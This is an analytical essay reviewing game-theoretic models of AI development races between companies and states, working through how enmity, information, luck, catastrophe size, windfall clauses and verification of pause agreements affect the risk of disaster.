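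Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the parameters. With two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

At e = 0.5, publishing every team's capability lowers the risk when µ is below about 1.67 and raises it when µ is higher. With private information, the danger comes from both teams being weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². With public information, the danger comes from the two teams being close in capability, and the chance of that falls only as 1/µ, so secrecy is safer at high µ. At low µ, almost every team is weak enough to take large risks when capabilities are secret, but when they are public, a team that sees it has a clear lead can be careful.

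The effect of extra teams can reverse too, though only with private information. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% when µ is 2, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% when µ is 4. The risk can fall because, with more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak one. This reversal matters less than the one over publicity. At this level of enmity, extra teams can raise the risk by more than 25 percentage points but never lower it by more than two, so someone with no idea of µ would still have good reason to prefer two teams.

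Even the conclusions that never reverse cover only one parameter at a time, so they may not show whether a policy that changes two parameters reduces risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity (e) by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. But sharing technology would probably bring the teams' capabilities closer together, which lowers µ. If it halves both parameters, taking e from 1 to 0.5 and µ from 2 to 1, the risk with two teams and public information stays at 42%, because it depends only on the ratio of µ to e. With private information, the risk rises from 33% to 56%.

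### What µ and e would be in the world

The unit for µ is the speed a team would gain by giving up all its precautions. If µ is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice that gain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets µ as the difficulty of building the AI compared with the difficulty of making it fully safe.

Developers do face a trade-off between safety and competitiveness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. But such delays cover only a small part of the range of possible precaution. Nobody has observed a leading company working without any precautions, and nobody knows what a company would have to give up to achieve complete safety.

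Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power. They doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Yet even bitter rivals would not cut many corners to build a slightly better tank. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also consider catastrophes far worse than losing. They use a similar quantity that combines hostility, benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly winning brings a military advantage.

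Estimating e requires comparing a rival's victory with a disaster, which again means comparing W with D. In the running example, e equals 2W/(W + D), so it is 0.2 when D is nine times W and 0.02 when D is ninety-nine times W. Comparative statics requires only a judgement about whether a treaty would make two governments fear each other's success less, which is much easier to make.

Modellers who want numbers sometimes infer parameter values from behaviour. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. One parameter controls how much an earlier arrival improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize. Gan sets it at the value that makes racing companies put half of their computing power into research. The race then takes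 18 months, compared with 69 months if the companies follow a common rule on how much research to do.

Gan rightly calls the numbers a scenario rather than an estimate. The model's parameter comes from assuming that companies race hard, so the model cannot be evidence that they will. If the race at full speed takes less than about 13 months, no value of the parameter produces the assumed behaviour.

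### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, a team with even the slightest lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. A state whose score is higher by g wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)), where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time when m is 6, and 99% of the time when m is 50. The 2013 model is the case in which m is infinite.

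Luck matters most when two states know that they are equally capable. In the 2013 model, both would abandon all precautions. When luck is included, lowering safety by ε raises the chance of winning by only mε/4. Balancing that against the added danger, as before, gives a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. With e = 0.9, the safety level is 11% when m is 20, 37% when m is 6, and 100% when m is about 2.2 or lower.

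Luck can reverse the conclusion that public information is more dangerous than private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below it. As m falls and luck becomes more important, states that know they are close in capability quickly become more careful, while a state that knows only its own capability has less reason to change. For the same µ and e, the disadvantage of public information also disappears when there is no luck at all, since the 2013 formulas then give a risk of 49.5% whether information is public or private.

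Other directions of effect still hold. More enmity never makes the race safer, and knowing no one's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own. Under both of these information conditions, greater decisiveness (m) raises the risk unless the risk is zero. With public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that the risk is higher when m is very large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, the risk rises sharply as m increases, then falls slightly once m passes 20.

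They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, and make overall safety a weighted average of both sides'. This raises the risk, because each state's precautions now have less effect on the outcome. With e = 1, µ = 1, no information and no luck, the risk is 50% if only the winner's precautions count and 75% if both sides' count equally. The weighted average still has only one source of danger, which depends on both sides' precautions. In the running example, letting the loser's system cause a catastrophe meant that a second builder added a new source of danger, which made pausing more attractive.

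Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest judging it by how confident people are about the pace of research. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb. They then spent heavily on building it and proportionately less on safety. This fits the model, but the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so enmity had risen too.

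Their other historical cases have a similar weakness. They classify the missile race as one with private capabilities, in which the United States believed it was far behind, and the space race as one with public capabilities and a small gap. Yet the Soviet boasts about missiles and the launch of Sputnik both date from October 1957 and involve the same two countries. The classification is reasonable, but someone who knows how each race turned out can easily find a category that fits.

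Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and more secrecy near the end. A government following this advice would need to know which stage the technology had reached. The 2013 conclusion that risk never rises with µ may also depend on the structure of the model. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race that unfolds over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap between the rivals in that model raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

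In more recent models, extra competitors mostly add to the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In Gan's model, total risk rises with the number of companies in every case calculated, even where each company slows down. The effect of giving every firm more resources is less clear, because it changes sign at a critical number of firms. Extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

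### When a company chooses what to reveal

In all these versions of the race, information arrives without anyone choosing to disclose it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a company that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning lets others protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But more advanced companies make such discoveries more often, so a rival may conclude from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up.

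Companies with valuable leads lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many of these companies might stay silent that most of the remaining warnings would come from companies not worth chasing. Over a wide range of parameter values, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings. Paying companies to publish then increases both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up.

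Ding also reaches a conclusion that requires no measurement. If a company's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident. The company pays to verify the danger and loses ground to its rival, so it would publish only if the warning reduced the risk by more than a faster race increased it. If the company had any other reward for publishing, it might do so even when the warning raised the risk.

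That condition is hard to check. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If warnings attract customers or investors, a company might publish one even when doing so makes an accident more likely. Ding notes that one cannot tell from public records whether this announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

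Companies could also publish their research rather than evidence of their progress. In Gan's model, if every company immediately published all its findings, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule, since no company could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. In the 2013 model, publication has the opposite effect when teams are equally capable, because each can still win by cutting safety. In practice, companies would delay some findings and withhold others, so publication would fall short of what Gan assumes. Gan also reports that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in a continuous race modelled by Fudenberg and Koh.

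### Sharing the prize

Bova and colleagues add a *windfall clause* to the 2013 model, an agreement that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Let t be the share pledged and g be how bad a firm considers the donation compared with a disaster, on the same scale as enmity. The firms then behave as if enmity were e × (1 − t)/(1 − tg) rather than e.

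Any pledge reduces effective enmity unless firms consider the donation as bad as a disaster. Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model, so the clause cannot raise it, whatever the values of µ and e. For example, two firms with public information, µ = 2 and e = 0.5 face a 23% risk without a clause. If they pledge half of the prize and g is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the risk to 13%. If they pledge all of it, the risk is zero because they have nothing left to race for.

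Firms can gain from this too, because a smaller prize may be worth more if disaster is less likely to destroy it. In the same example, two firms that do not yet know their capabilities would both be better off pledging everything if g is below about 0.42. This threshold rises as the race becomes more dangerous, so firms have the most reason to sign when the clause would do the most good.

The model assumes that the winner can share the prize. Profits can be shared, but a donation would do little to reassure a government that fears a rival's military power. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings to enforce the pledge. They argue that firms have a strong incentive to make their promises credible, but firms may have no way to do so.

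Firms in a close race often have even more reason to sign once capabilities are known. But a firm far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway would be giving money away by signing, for no extra safety. Since the clause needs every signature, that firm could block it by refusing.

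## How the chance of catastrophe decides which game is being played

When D is nine times W, the build-or-pause game is a prisoner's dilemma if q is 0.05 and a coordination game if q is 0.2. Two comparisons show where the game changes from one to the other.

If the rival pauses, a player gets 0 by pausing too and (1 − q)W − qD by building. These payoffs are equal when q = W/(W + D), a threshold usually written q\*. If the rival builds, building is better than pausing by (1 − q)W, which is positive whenever q is below 1. So below q\*, building is best whatever the rival does. Above q\*, the best reply is to copy the rival, and mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual building.

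When D = 9W, q\* is 1/10. At q = 0.2, with W = 1, the payoffs are:

| | Pause | Build |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **Build** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

A threshold is useful because people need only agree which side of it q is on. An adviser who puts q at 15% and one who puts it at 60% can both accept that it is above 10%. People don't have to agree on D either. Someone who believes q is 5% and D is 30W has a threshold of 3.2%, and someone who believes q is 20% and D is 5W has a threshold of 16.7%. Each puts q above their own threshold, so both think they are in a coordination game.

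*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the threshold to answer Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas on safety advocates' own view, building AGI is the same as using it. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. But the formula gives 50% only when D equals W, meaning that catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good. One reader suggested that some decision-makers might see it that way, because fast progress could decide whether they die of old age or live almost forever. The author replied that most people in government don't think in those terms, though heads of AI companies might.

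How bad it would be to lose has no effect on q\*, because nobody loses to a rival that pauses. It does affect how sure a player must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Suppose D = 9W and losing is as bad as winning is good. At q = 0.2, a player should pause only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above 44%. This rises to 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. Just above the threshold, at q = 0.11, a player needs to be 90% sure of its rival even without that increase. A player who thinks its rival is equally likely to build or pause should pause only when q is above 18%. Ash's fear of losing therefore cannot turn a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still be a good reason to race.

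In the earlier deadlock example, where the penalty for losing is only 0.2, the game is deadlock when q is below about 4.3%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a coordination game above 10%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated race with a similar lower boundary. Before accounting for risk, each player's expected score is 68 points if both always play unsafely and 59 if both always play safely. Mutual safety is better for both once the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. But unsafe play still has a higher payoff in every round, so crossing this boundary puts the players in a dilemma.

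### A first-mover advantage and a shared cost

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues leads to a similar threshold without using q, W or D. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. Both payoffs are positive, since the second country also benefits from using the technology. If one country accelerates and the other keeps to the baseline pace, the slower one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs each fall by c.

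The cost c is the increase in the probability of a disaster caused by accelerating, multiplied by the disaster's size. If accelerating adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a loss of 40, c is 2. It is also 2 for someone who thinks that accelerating adds 20 points to the chance of a loss of 10.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, but accelerating also subtracts c, so mutual restraint is stable if c is larger than the gain. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

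| What a country does | Payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the baseline, as does the other | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerates alone | 8.2 − c | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates | 5.8 − c | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Accelerates, as does the other | 7 − c | 6 | 5 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at c = 1 and a coordination game at c = 2. However large c is, restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the model makes the hard-to-justify assumption that both countries incur c even if the slower, more careful one builds AGI first. If only the winner's AGI could do damage, a lone accelerator would risk incurring c only 70% of the time, and mutual restraint would be stable when c is above 1.2/0.7, or about 1.7. When c is above 1.2/0.3 = 4, restraint would be best whatever the rival did, because a careful country that won would prevent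 the disaster.

In a second version, the race lasts for many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and the countries then earn interim returns from the AI they already have. Each country gets C if both keep to the baseline, while a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country chooses its pace once and for all, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

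Suppose p is 0.9, so that a race has on average nine rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. If C is 1 and F is 1.5, a lone accelerator earns an extra 0.5 in each of those rounds, which raises the cost needed for restraint from 1.2 to 5.7. Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the things that make restraint easier, which is true if caution brings higher interim returns than speed. If speed brings higher returns, as it may for companies that lose customers by testing longer, expecting AGI to take longer makes restraint harder.

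Restraint is much easier to sustain if each country can respond to what the other has done. Under a *grim trigger*, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If each earns 1 per round when both accelerate, a country that cheats gets the extra 0.5 for only one round, and c needs to be only about 0.6 instead of 5.7. This works only if the rival notices the cheating, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

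Root, also at RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would give the United States and China the highest economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Cooperation in that game means not sabotaging the other country's project, so a promise to slow one's own research would not be enough.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A winner that paused has a completely safe system, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 minus the *winner's advantage*, which runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. A catastrophe harms each country by K times the value of a safe victory.

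Racing also makes a country more likely to win, by an amount that depends on σ, the level of technological uncertainty. Between equally capable countries, a racer beats a pauser 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% of the time when σ is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the countries always builds it, so σ measures only how much luck affects who builds it first. For the same reason, a "pause" in the model is a delay that ends in a safe system, not a lasting ban.

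In an example with two equally capable countries, a winner's advantage of 1 and σ = 0.1, each country has an even chance of a safe victory if both pause, so each expects 0.5. A country that races against a pausing rival expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15K), which is less than 0.5 when K is above about 1.6. Against a racing rival, a country expects 0.425 − 0.15K if it races and 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15K if it pauses, so pausing is better when K is above about 8.9.

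These two thresholds separate three of the four worlds. Below 1.6 both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call *Preemption*. From 1.6 to 8.9 they are in *Trust*, a coordination game. Above 8.9 they are in *Safe Harmony*, where each pauses whatever the other does. When σ is 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing gives less of an advantage.

The fourth world, *Subversion*, requires one country to be well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and σ is again 0.1. When K is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard races because it has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. Above 3.6, both pause. A lead can therefore make a pause harder or easier to reach. At K = 2, equally capable countries could have agreed to pause,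 but these two could not. At K = 4, these two both pause without needing to trust each other.

The running example is a special case of this model. As σ shrinks towards zero, a racer always beats an equally capable pauser, just as a lone builder always wins in the running example. A mutual pause is worth 0.5, so winning adds 0.5 and a catastrophe at K = 4 takes away 4.5, which is equivalent to D = 9W. With σ at zero, the lower threshold is K = 2.3, which makes q\* equal to 15%. The upper threshold disappears, because the harmony game depends on a careful country having some chance of beating a reckless one through luck.

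### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. They cite a median of about 5% for human extinction, and report that between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. They also cite an older survey's estimate of 31% for a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. They call 15% an evidence-based estimate but give no calculation that derives it from these figures. If about half of the respondents say at least 10%, the median is about 10%, not 15%. The survey questions were also about the future as a whole, whereas the model's parameter is the chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins.

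In the model, the 15% is both the risk a racing country accepts and the amount of speed it gains, so changing it changes both. The left half of the table below varies the two together, as the model does. The right half varies only the risk and holds the racer's advantage at its original level. All figures are values of K for equal countries, with σ = 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1.

| Risk from racing | Pausing is stable above | Pausing is always best above | Stable above, with speed held fixed | Always best above, with speed held fixed |
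|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

When the chance of catastrophe and the speed gained by racing rise together, a riskier race makes a mutual pause easier to keep but makes it harder for a country to pause alone. The second effect comes entirely from the extra speed: a racer wins 95% of the time when the chance of catastrophe is 30%, but only 62% of the time when it is 5%. If racing became more dangerous without becoming faster, both thresholds would fall. Predicting whether bad news about safety would encourage restraint therefore requires knowing whether the news also changes estimates of how much time precautions take.

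The result also depends on the assumption that pausing removes all risk. If a winner that had paused still caused a catastrophe 5% of the time, and a racer's advantage stayed the same, mutual pausing would be stable only when K was above 2.7, rather than 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but the model depends on K, the harm from a catastrophe *relative to the value of winning*. If governments now also value winning more, K may not have risen.

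### How much winning is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known argument for racing. According to Aschenbrenner, superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and a country that falls months behind may stay behind for good. He thinks any arms-control agreement would be "extremely unstable" because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. In the running example, his view means that W is very large and that a country that cheats on an agreement will probably win.

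Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the advantage would be decisive but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if states care most about survival, a race for such an advantage makes war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely, and they conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. If W doubles while D stays the same, q\* rises from 10% to 18%. But a larger W also raises q, because a rival that expects to be dominated has more reason to attack first. Whether the game changes depends on whether q or q\* rises faster, and the assumption of a decisive advantage does not settle that.

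In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the advantage would be decisive. A country might need a very large lead to dominate a rival with slightly weaker AI, and such a lead would be hard to keep. Competitors can copy a model's behaviour through ordinary access to it, and the companies could not yet stop a determined state from stealing a model. A country about to lose might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. A very rapid improvement in AI could produce a large enough lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case nobody would have the advantage. They concede that none of this is conclusive, since AI might also help companies protect their models.

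Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as changes to a payoff table. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 4 if only it races, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only it holds back. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the advantage may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

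That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Racing is now only as good as restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case from their own premises. They subtract the catastrophic risks only when both countries race, although most of the dangers they describe are present when only one does. Taking another point off the payoff for racing alone would lower it to 2 and produce a coordination game.

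They also argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, so the belief that there is a race could be self-fulfilling. Any game in which the players choose once and at the same time leaves out this influence, which is a good reason to prefer models with repeated moves.

The fact that companies are racing doesn't settle the dispute over which game they are playing, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor, and acknowledges that this sounds odd when the competitors all say they are racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off from achieving AGI. Aschenbrenner could therefore be wrong about the type of game and still be right that the race will continue.

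The type of game affects what could stop a race. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Such statements would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game they could be enough to stop the race if the companies believe each other.

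### Making cheating less profitable

Aschenbrenner's second claim, that breaking an agreement would be easy, depends partly on violations being hard to detect. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to other countries what the chip had been doing. They use a simple game to examine whether an agreement based on such chips would last.

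Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each country, and winning a race is worth at most 1.5. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If one country cheats, the other eventually finds out and a race begins, which has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the cheating country's expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. This is less than the 1 it would get from keeping the agreement as long as that chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think it plausible that the chips would reveal cheating early enough to keep the chance below 74%.

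They give two reasons for assuming a risk of at least 10%. First, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey was at least 5%, and the risk should be higher if countries don't coordinate. Second, governments that thought the risk was low would have little interest in an agreement. The second reason is acceptable for designing a chip, since the chip needs to work only if somebody wants it. But it also means that the conclusion, that an agreement could last, applies only to governments that are already worried.

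The result depends much more on the value of winning than on the chance of catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5, the agreement is stable as long as a cheat's chance of winning is below 74%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would lower that limit to 67%. Raising the value of winning to 2 would lower it to 56%, and raising it to 3 would lower it to 37%, which a cheat's chance of winning would exceed even with no head start. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They say a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put the figure between 2 and 10.

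On the running example's scale, the paper's payoffs make D only twice W, so q\* is one third. The paper gives a different formula for this threshold, which does not follow from the paper's stability condition. A 10% risk is well below one third, so without detection the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Detection changes the game by giving the rival time to respond, which lowers q\*. The same happens when D is nine times W. If a builder who breaks a pause wins only 75% of the safe outcomes and loses the rest, q\* falls from 10% to 5.3%, and if the builder wins 60%, it falls to 2.2%.

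Fudenberg and Koh calculate how quickly firms would have to detect cheating. In their model, two firms advance their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

Suppose that a firm's progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, a rival's progress at full speed lowers them at a rate of 30% a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Profits then grow at 20% a year if both firms race and at 10% if both slow down to keep pace with safety research. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, keeping pace can last only if that risk is at least 10% a year, enough to cancel the extra growth from racing.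 Above 25% a year, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, either outcome is possible. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 4% and 10%.

These figures apply when each firm can see the other's progress immediately. If a firm can keep a new model secret before releasing it, an agreement to keep pace may fail even above the lower threshold. With the original figures, and firms that discount future profits at 30% a year, the longest period of secrecy that still allows an agreement is about eight months if the risk is 12% a year, 22 months if it is 15%, and four and a half years if it is 20%.

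## Why models disagree about whether a worse catastrophe deters a race

In the build-or-pause game, a large enough D makes a mutual pause stable. Roussel and colleagues find that a catastrophe can even be bad enough for a country to pause while its rival races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), by contrast, concludes that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. The models differ on what the players can do and what they can expect of each other, so no estimate of D could settle the disagreement. This is *structural uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which model is right rather than which numbers to put into it.

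### A loss that cancels out

Tan considers two countries competing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability q, the system is unsafe and each country loses D. If the system is safe, the countries divide a prize worth V, and the other country, the follower, gets a share S. Tan expects S to be close to zero, because AGI would let the leader dominate its rival.

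The leader's expected payoff is (1 − q)(1 − S)V − qD − I, and the follower's is (1 − q)SV − qD. Both include the expected loss qD, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is better than following when V is above I/((1 − q)(1 − 2S)), a threshold that does not depend on D. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*.

Deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above a second threshold, (I + qD)/((1 − q)(1 − S)), which does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*. In this region, a country deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. The table shows an example with q = 0.1, I = 0.9, S = 0 and V = 1.5.

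| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading | Suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | None |
| 9 | −0.45 | −0.9 | 0.45 | V between 1 and 2 |
| 99 | −9.45 | −9.9 | 0.45 | V between 1 and 12 |

The countries deploy at the same value of V in every row, so a larger D does not cause more deployment. The region widens as D grows because deployments that would have been worthwhile become ones that both countries should regret.

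Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. That follows if the disaster changes only the countries' estimates of D. If it also convinces them that failure is more likely, the first threshold rises, because a catastrophe destroys the prize. In Tan's formula, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 has a modest effect, moving that threshold from 1 to 1.8.

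Nuclear deterrence works differently, according to Tan, because a country that holds back from a first strike normally survives. Waiting is then worth about zero rather than −qD, so the loss D still affects the choice between attacking and waiting. The threshold for attacking becomes (I + qD)/(1 − q), where q is now the chance that the strike fails to prevent retaliation. This threshold equals the upper edge of the suicide region when S is zero. In these formulas, deterrence differs from a suicidal race only in what a country gets by waiting.

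### The premises behind the cancellation

The severity of a catastrophe, D, has no effect on a country's decision only if that decision does not change the chance of catastrophe. Three premises in Tan's model together guarantee this condition, and a fourth makes losing the race so bad that countries hurry.

The first premise is that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan uses it to explain why RAND's simple model gave a different answer. Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start racing, whereas Tan's countries are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate. Suppose instead that if one country waits, so does the other. With D = 9, each then compares −0.45 from deploying with 0 from waiting, and waits. If I and S are both zero, the suicide region covers every q above V/(V + D), which is the threshold q\* with V in place of W. Any two countries that are able to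 wait are therefore playing a coordination game in Tan's suicide region.

An argument that Tan does not develop supports the first premise. If both countries expect deployment to become worthwhile next year, each has a reason to deploy slightly earlier than the other, and this repeats until going first no longer gives an advantage. But this argument holds only if the rival is ready to deploy almost immediately. Tan assumes that the chance of catastrophe falls as safety research continues. If it falls at a rate of 20% a year, it is 13.5% after ten years of research and 11.1% after eleven. A country whose restraint delayed the first deployment by that extra year would cut the expected loss by 0.22 when D is 9 and by 2.4 when D is 99. The first premise therefore fails most easily, because any delay makes the decision depend on D again.

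Tan also assumes that a catastrophe hurts the follower as much as the leader. This is hard to dispute for human extinction but easier to dispute for smaller disasters, where a government could make the deployer pay. Tan proposes that a country deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D because deployment puts both countries at risk, and Tan accepts that nobody could deposit that much to cover global ruin.

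The deposit could perhaps be smaller than Tan suggests. In Tan's description, the country forfeits the deposit whether or not a disaster follows, but in the formula it loses the deposit only when the system turns out to be unsafe. If the forfeit were certain, a deposit of 2qD would be enough. With q = 0.1 and D = 9, that is 1.8 rather than 18.

The third premise is that the danger is the same whoever builds, and that a second builder adds no further danger. Tan's game ends with the first deployment, so a second system never matters. Roussel and colleagues also stop at the first system, but in their model the risk depends on the winner's own precautions. If two equally capable countries both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one of them pauses, it falls to 12.3%, because the careful country sometimes wins anyway. Because of that 2.7-percentage-point reduction, pausing is the best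 reply to a racing rival when the loss from a catastrophe is large enough. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country that loses the race might go on to build its own system, and so affect the risk in another way.

A worse catastrophe (a larger D) can also make a country race harder if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20% chance. Deploying first then reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × D, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*. When D is 9, this reduction offsets everything the country would lose by deploying, so it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first.

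The cancellation does not depend on the fourth premise, that the loser gets almost nothing, because D is absent from the first threshold whatever S is. But S strongly affects the pressure to deploy. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize doubles the first threshold from 1 to 2. If the countries split the prize equally, neither gains by leading, and the suicide region disappears. Tan calculates how large the follower's share must be for countries to deploy no earlier than a planner who cared about both of them. In the example, it is a third when D is 9 and 48% when D is 99, and it never exceeds a half. A government could therefore know that an equal split was enough without knowing D, but it would still have to find a way to share military power.

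### A race against safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms respond to what the other does, instead of assuming that the rival races regardless. Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only while the leading firm is above a *safety threshold*. Safety research raises this threshold at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, and a firm is *pacing* when it advances at that same speed.

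Above the threshold, the yearly rate of disaster, called the *hazard*, may increase with how far the leading firm is past it. If the firm pauses, its existing system remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

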